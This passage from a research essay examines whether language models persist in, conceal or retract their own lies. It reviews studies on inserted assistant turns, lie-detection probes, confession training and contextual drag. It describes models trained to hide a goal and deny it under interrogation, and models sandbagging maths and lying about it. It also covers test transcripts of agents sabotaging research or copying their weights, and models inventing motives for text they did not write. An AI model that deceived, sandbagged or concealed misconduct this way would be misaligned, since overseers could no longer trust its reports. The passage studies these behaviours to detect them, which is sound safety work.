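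How often models detected foreign text was almost unrelated to how often they resisted it, with a correlation of 0.08 across models, kinds of insertion and directions. As the table above shows, Opus 4.5 often followed a foreign opening even when it had detected it, and often abandoned the position in a foreign earlier turn without reporting that the turn was foreign.

Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while an argument against Opus's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Going against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, and style had no clear effect. Part of that 32-fold increase comes from how the comparison is set up, because a model that resists an argument for its own preference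 has to give that preference up. For Gemini 3 Flash, detection was sensitive to the preference but not to the style.

In one inserted turn, Opus 4.5 appeared to choose a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden. When asked for a final answer, it switched to the wildflowers and explained that its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued". The model had not written that first answer, so it invented the motive. The models in Shkolnikov's guessing game similarly explained choices that had been made for them at random.

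A set of 331 more serious questions, about ethics and the model's own conduct, gave a similar result. With inserted reasoning, the resistance rate of Opus 4.5 rose from 49% on the trivial questions to 87%, while its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, which is close to chance. One inserted turn contained the claim that waking a niece for school is immoral. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it". On these questions, it almost never disowned the inserted text, and instead either objected to the question or treated the text as its own mistake.

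A model that apologises for an inserted turn is treating it much as it would treat a real one, which partly answers the sceptics. Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue thousands of conversations, most of which contained a replaced assistant turn, and every model mentioned tampering unprompted in fewer than 1% of its replies. Researchers can also make inserted text harder to detect. When it imitated five of Opus 4.5's own normal answers, the model detected 6% of the inserted reasoning and none of the other two kinds of inserted text.

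### When the inserted text shows serious misconduct

The results look quite different in tests of whether a model continues misconduct already under way. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did things like sabotage research or copy its own weights to another location. They cut each transcript partway through, let the tested model continue, and asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. If those answers reflect real awareness, that is a problem for tests such as UK AISI's sabotage evaluation, where a model might behave well because it recognises that the history isn't its own.

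Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for this test without transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really had stolen its own weights, and such transcripts are hard to get. A model that denied all serious misconduct, including its own, could also reach 88%.

Other results suggest this is a real possibility. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost every transcript of software repair work, including most of its own successful repairs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

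In some of GPT-5.2's messages, the testing software had also left tags that human readers of the transcripts couldn't see. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Leaving them in shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on ordinary chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on software repairs. Opus 4.5 can therefore answer "not me" because of how the work turned out or because of leftover formatting, without recognizing who wrote the text.

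### Which way the results are biased

Inserted turns can make a lapse look less persistent than it really is. Suppose that a model disowns the inserted lie in a share d of conversations and then acts as if the lie had never happened. The measured effect would be

measured effect = (1 − d) × real effect

The error is small if d is 9%, as it is for complete turns about trivial preferences, but only an eighth of the effect would remain if d were 88%.

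Silent resistance may be a bigger problem for experiments that insert a lie. The inserted statement is usually one the model would not have made, and models tend to return to what they would have said anyway. Opus 4.5 resisted more often when it held a preference more consistently, although its detection rate hardly changed. A model that lies on its own is already inclined to lie in that situation, so it may be more likely to stand by the lie. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn, and most leniently when they had really produced it.

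A continuation cue biases the results in the other direction, sometimes by a lot. In the assistant histories that Liu and colleagues built, it raised the share of misaligned replies from at most 5% to between 19% and 52%. So if an experiment finds that bad behaviour spread to unrelated topics, the first thing to check is whether the prompt asked for more of the same, and if it finds that a lie had hardly any effect, whether the model would ever have told that lie.

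### Parts of a better test

Two studies of ordinary mistakes come close to separating these effects. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, about the latitudes of cities. They then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it revise its answer. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible, and in 32.5% when a placeholder hid that answer.

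In another version, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Evidently, seeing an answer made Gemma stick to it only if the answer appeared to be its own. Even then, Gemma didn't always stick to it. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible.

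Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the assistant's turn, for instance the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in assistant's turn) / P(correct | error in user's message)

Across 14 open models that don't reason privately, models reached the right answer an average of 64.5% less often when the error was in their own turn than when it was in a user's message. One reason could be that a model can stop after its own "The answer is 3" but has to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of role and position in the conversation.

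The results were much less clear for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui attributed these errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models presumably can't recognise many of their own errors, whoever they are attributed to, while researchers tend to plant errors that models can recognise.

### Four versions of one lie

A test for deception could combine these ideas. Like the missing experiment on unrelated questions, it would start from lies that the model told unprompted, such as a false claim to have run tests. But the researcher would prepare these four versions of each conversation:

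1. **Own lie.** The model's reply stays as it was, along with its private reasoning if the software keeps it.
2. **Inserted lie.** The same claim appears in the assistant's turn in another writer's words.
3. **Attributed lie.** The text is the same as in the second version, but a note says that a different assistant wrote it.
4. **Truth.** The assistant's turn says that it has not run the tests.

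The second version changes the words so that it differs from the first. If the researcher inserted the same words after the same conversation, and the software stripped the earlier reasoning, the two versions would be identical token for token, and the model couldn't treat them differently. An inserted lie can differ from a natural one only in its wording, its missing reasoning, or its placement in a conversation where the model would normally have told the truth. A careful study would vary these one at a time.

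With F for a new falsehood later in the conversation, the total effect of the model's own lie splits into three parts:

P(F | own) − P(F | truth) = [P(F | own) − P(F | inserted)] + [P(F | inserted) − P(F | attributed)] + [P(F | attributed) − P(F | truth)]

The first bracket is the part of the effect that tests with inserted lies miss. The second is the part due to the lie appearing to be the model's own, and the third is the part due to a false claim being in the conversation, no matter who made it. If the four rates were 12%, 9%, 5% and 4%, the total effect would be 8 percentage points, with 3 from the first bracket, 4 from the second and 1 from the third.

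Each version should run with and without a request to carry on as before. Sceptics would expect the lie to affect answers to unrelated questions, such as the one about ibuprofen, only with the request. The character view predicts that even without the request, the model's own lie and the inserted lie will make false answers to such questions more likely, but the attributed lie will not. Questions about the test output are less useful for comparing the coherence and concealment views, because both predict fewer false answers after an attributed lie. The model can contradict another assistant without contradicting itself, and it has no lie of its own to hide.

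The true version might also affect the results, because an assistant that volunteers "I have not run the tests" looks unusually honest, and its later answers might be more honest than normal as a result. A fifth version could follow Li and colleagues and replace the reply with a neutral placeholder of the same length. This would show whether the lie raises the rate of falsehoods or the admission lowers it. Li and colleagues also note that replayed user messages can't react to the changed history. A user who had just read that nobody ran the tests wouldn't ask for their output, so the next message has to make sense in every version.

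Finally, the researcher should ask the model whether it wrote the earlier turns, but only in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question itself might change the model's behavior. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its text might be foreign, its resistance to inserted text rose by 17 to 45 points. In the first version, where the model did write the lie, every "not me" would be a false alarm, so the study would also provide the missing rate at which a model disowns its own lies.

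## Does the model still know the truth, and when does it take the claim back?

When the assistant in the invented coding example makes up test output, it may have lost track of the truth, as in the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. In that case it is mistaken rather than lying. Or the model may still represent that no tests ran and write the false output anyway.

The concealment view requires that the model still represent the truth, because a model can't deliberately hide a fact that it doesn't represent. But finding that representation wouldn't prove the view, since the model may instead be keeping its text coherent or playing a character who lies.

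The timing of a retraction is more informative. If the model is keeping its text coherent, it should retract the claim once a correction becomes the natural thing to write next. If it is playing a liar, it should keep denying that it lied even when the truth would do no harm. If it is concealing the truth, it should admit it once it has little to lose by doing so. A ready admission is therefore evidence against concealment only if the model had something to lose.

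### Recognising a mistake without escaping it

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether reasoning models can disregard a wrong answer. They gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two failed attempts by strong open models. They told the models to check each attempt before writing their own solution. They used only problems that the strong models solved in some attempts but not all.

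The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament and on the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. (The researchers tested the proprietary models only on mathematics, because of the cost.)

| Model | Mathematics, problem alone | With one wrong attempt | Game of 24, problem alone | With one wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | – | – |
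| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 78.3% | 41.6% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points in mathematics. In the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues also represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written without it, so the models were reusing part of its structure.

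Telling the models outright that the attempt was wrong didn't fix the issue. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at runs in which the model had correctly judged the attempt wrong. In these runs, the Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than when given the problem alone. GPT-OSS-20B still got only 33.9% of the mathematics answers right, even though this selection should favour runs that were going well.

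A model can therefore recognise a claim as false and still be influenced by it, even when it has nothing to hide. So a model that rejects a false claim in a separate session but builds on it in the original conversation, as GPT-4 did with its invented factors, is not necessarily hiding anything.

But the comparison with lies is imperfect. A model can know that an attempt at a mathematics problem is wrong without knowing the right answer, whereas a model that recognises "I ran the tests" as false knows that it didn't run them. The attempts were also presented as drafts for the model to review, not as its own earlier turns.

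### A liar's turns without the instruction to lie

The dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues built to train lie detectors includes a closer match. It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, and in one group, called "persona prefill", a model takes over a conversation from a liar. The researchers constructed it as follows:

1. They wrote a note of the true facts of a situation and two personas, one that maintains a false claim about it and one that states what the records show.
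2. A model played one of the personas for four, six or eight exchanges, with another model as the user. The conversation ended with a yes/no question about the central claim.
3. They deleted the persona's instructions but kept the note of true facts and the conversation.
4. A model answered the final question.

In one example, the note records that a used car battery tested at 74% of its original capacity. The persona, a technician who sells such batteries on the side, has told a buyer that it tested at 92%. When the buyer asks whether the company's equipment measured the 92%, the model confirms it in its final reply and names the technician, the machine and the date of the test. All three details come from the note, so the model evidently drew on the note while contradicting the note's main finding.

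Deleting the instructions also removes most of the motive, because only they mentioned the technician's monthly quota, the side income and the threat of losing the job. If the model continues the lie without this information, concealment is a hard explanation to support, although the model could still infer that a seller wants to make a sale. Coherence and character both explain the lie well, and the final question can't distinguish between them because it is about the original false claim.

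The honest persona serves as a control. If models lied as often after honest turns as after deceptive ones, the situation would be producing the lies. But the dataset can't show how often either history led to a lie, because the researchers balanced it to contain 2,000 transcripts for each combination of persona and final answer.

The dataset is also limited as evidence because only 3,101 of its 8,000 final answers came from a model that saw exactly the stored transcript. For another 4,311, the researchers added an instruction to answer truthfully or deceptively and removed it afterwards. The remaining 588 came from a separate procedure with an extra question.

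The label "deceptive" also describes the persona, whose statements may still be true. In another example, a clinic director is supposed to hide a mix-up of sperm donors but names the correct donor in the first reply. An honest final answer after such a conversation isn't a retraction, because the director never told the planned lie.

### What the model's internal activity shows

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect falsehoods in these transcripts. They often added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in both possible answers, and compared the probe's scores:

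contrast = score after "Yes." − score after "No."

If the earlier reply was a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is an admission, so the contrast should be high. On transcripts held out from training, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for a large Qwen model, and a simple linear probe reached 0.925. These scores combine all 28 groups, so they don't show how well the probes did on the persona conversations alone.

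The probes detected more than dishonest wording. About 39,000 final answers are stock phrases such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which are true in some transcripts and false in others. But the transcripts contain the facts, or the facts are common knowledge, so a probe could succeed by detecting a contradiction that any careful reader would notice. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model knew it was lying.

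A harder test used a model trained to have a secret. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free plan, so the same denial was a lie only when made to business customers.

The probe separated these lies to business customers from honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 0.997, but it flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs made to free users. The wording didn't distinguish the two cases, so the model's internal activity must have reflected whether the secret applied. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, a lapse that changes the assistant's character might also change what the model treats as true about itself.

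Another model had been trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English and to deny it. The probe did poorly on this model, with an AUC of 0.63, possibly because the model didn't represent its denials as false. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an earlier example of the model doing badly on purpose. A model may therefore be more likely to represent a denial as false when the transcript contains evidence of the lapse, as in the coding example, whether or not it admits the lapse.

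### How to establish what a model believes

In most experiments on lying, researchers assume that the model knows the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to produce the words.

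Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models and kept only replies in which the private reasoning contained the hidden belief. For example, one model reasons that the user is a woman but tells her that it has no information about her gender. Because the researchers had trained the reasoning too, it could have been another learned script. To check this, they gave some of the models new tasks that depended on the belief but didn't ask about it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender.

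The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. The models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't score 100%, because it could answer some of the questions without using it.

The same method would work for a lapse. After the false claim about the tests, a researcher could ask the coding assistant to list what still needs to be done before the program is released. If "run the tests" is on the list, the model still represents the truth. If it isn't, the model may have lost track of the truth or may be keeping up the lie.

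In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check. They asked each question in a neutral setting and again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. About a quarter of the labels changed after GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers. Some of the apparent lies were probably random changes of answer.

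Repeating the neutral question makes the check stricter. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. A model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time would give it ten times in a row in only about 3% of cases (0.7¹⁰). The researchers then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. When the models switched to that answer, the best probe could tell almost perfectly that it wasn't their own, at least in Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, so those models hadn't forgotten their original answer.

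Another weakness of neutral questions is that the pressure itself might change what the model treats as true. A model playing a company spokesperson may take the company's story as fact while it plays that role. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their labels would then be wrong.

A model may also have no access to the real reasons for its answers. In one setting studied by Hopkins and colleagues, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the right answer. When the star was next to a wrong answer, the model often picked that answer and then gave a reason based on the content of the question. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may never have received the information that the star mattered.

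### Do different lies have anything in common?

If a lapse made the model generally dishonest, its lies might share an internal pattern, and a detector trained on one kind of lie should then recognise others. Cooney and colleagues trained three detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell, then tested them on their trained models. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

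| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the model's activity during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads its answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of this drop is due to badly placed thresholds. The first probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time. A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the private reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which gave this detector an advantage.

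The last row of the table matters most for the character view. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that models answer unrelated questions differently after a lie, which could mean that lying changes the model's whole character. In models trained to lie, the same method did no better than chance, and its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from the instruction to lie. It is also possible that trained lies change unrelated answers in a way that a classifier trained on instructed lies would miss.

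Hopkins and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Gemma 3 models to report their own lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. The training transferred between lies that were superficially similar. Training on false denials of the ability to draw with text characters helped the models detect deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to be incapable, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

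However, the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on contradictions within a transcript also detected Chinese models' false statements about politically sensitive topics, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The best type of probe scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on six of seven trained models that Cooney and colleagues had published. The probes read internal activity directly and were trained on about 153,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 per training set for Hopkins and colleagues.

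So there may be a common signal that is hard to find with less data. But that signal could mean only "this statement is false". A model could represent that in every lie it tells without having become generally dishonest.

### Asking the model directly

Hopkins and colleagues use "Are you sure?" to test whether a model stands by its lie, but they don't report how often models did. Their chess example shows why standing by an answer is weak evidence that the first lie influenced the second answer. The prompt threatens the model with deletion if it plays too well, and the model chooses the worse of two moves. When asked whether this was the best move and told to reconsider, it chooses the same move again. But the model also sticks to its choice in the version without a threat, where it chooses the correct move. In the version with the threat, the threat is still in the prompt when the model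 is asked to reconsider, so the threat alone could explain why it repeats the worse move.

Asking "Did you lie?" works better, at least with capable models. Without special training, Qwen3-235B's answers separated lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the format of the question. Smaller models scored close to chance.

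A model can have a high AUC and still rarely admit its lies. Suppose that a model gives "I lied" a probability of 10% after every lie and 1% after every honest reply. The AUC is then a perfect 1 because the probabilities separate every lie from every honest reply, but the model still denies nine lies out of ten.

The Bird Labs model is an extreme case. The business version denied having the goal in all 92 interrogations, even though interrogators questioned it over three rounds and sometimes promised confidentiality or claimed to know the secret already. Yet when the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully, its preference between "Yes" and "No" separated its lies from its honest denials with an AUC of 0.99. When a user gave a password that its training had linked to disclosure, it revealed the goal in 99 of 100 cases. It knew the goal in both situations, and the password only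 gave it permission to disclose it.

The researchers trained the model to behave this way, so its apparent concealment doesn't show that models conceal their lapses spontaneously. It does show that a model can repeatedly deny the truth while fully knowing it.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that models detected lies better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. They suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character, and that a third-person question avoids this problem. The same difference would also appear if the models were concealing their lies, since a model that accuses another speaker admits nothing about itself. But the simplest first-person prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, while the third-person prompt let the model explain its judgment before giving a score from 1 to 100. Some of the difference may therefore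 come from the chance to reason.

### Admissions that cost nothing

In OpenAI's work on confessions, the model answers the user as usual and then, on request, writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have confessed to 78% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in only 6%, it would have confessed to about 27%.

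When the model confesses, it evidently either kept track of what it did or could work it out from the transcript. A confession is also hard to explain on the character view, because a committed liar should lie in the report too. The character view can explain it only if the request for a report makes the model take on a different, more honest character.

This test is weaker evidence against concealment than it may seem. An agent that conceals the truth only to avoid a penalty should admit it when admitting it carries none. Lying in the main answer and confessing afterwards could even be the best policy, because the grader still rewards the main answer.

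The training made the confessions only slightly more honest, which suggests that the model was already fairly willing to confess when asked in this way. This is some evidence against a strong, general tendency to conceal. It would be stronger evidence if the model had expected its admission to have consequences.

### Training a model to start again

Zhang and colleagues proposed that models rarely take back a claim because their training text contains so few corrections. If so, showing them many corrections should help. Cheng and colleagues tried something close to this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose performance wrong attempts had hurt most. They built about 40,000 examples in which the model checks a wrong attempt, judges it incorrect, and then solves the problem from scratch without referring to it. In another 40,000, the model judges a correct attempt to be correct and reuses the answer.

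The table shows the model's accuracy on problems from four mathematics competitions when the prompt contained one wrong attempt.

| Competition | Before training | After training | Before training, problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 20.7% | 51.9% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% | 19.2% | 40.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% | 27.8% | 58.6% |

Accuracy rose in all four competitions, but except in AIME 2024 the gains were small compared with the accuracy lost. In the runs where the model correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, accuracy rose by 11 to 24 points in three competitions and fell by about 5 in AIME 2025. So part of the problem was that the model hadn't learned what to do after noticing a mistake. But most of the loss remained, so either a shortage of corrections in the training text explains at most part of it, or this method is a poor way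 to make up for that shortage. Wu and colleagues likewise found that training on artificial errors did little to help models fix their own.

The training also made the model worse at using correct attempts, although half of the examples had taught it to reuse them. This fits the coherence view, which holds that a model builds on whatever its text already contains, good or bad. Concealment gives no reason to expect this result, because the model had nothing to gain by defending another model's failed attempt.

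Training a model to correct harmless mistakes might have a different effect on a false claim to have run the tests, because withdrawing that claim may lose the user's approval, a risk the model doesn't face when it restarts a mathematics problem. If the training made models retract harmless false claims but not those that helped them win approval, the remaining lies would be good evidence of concealment.
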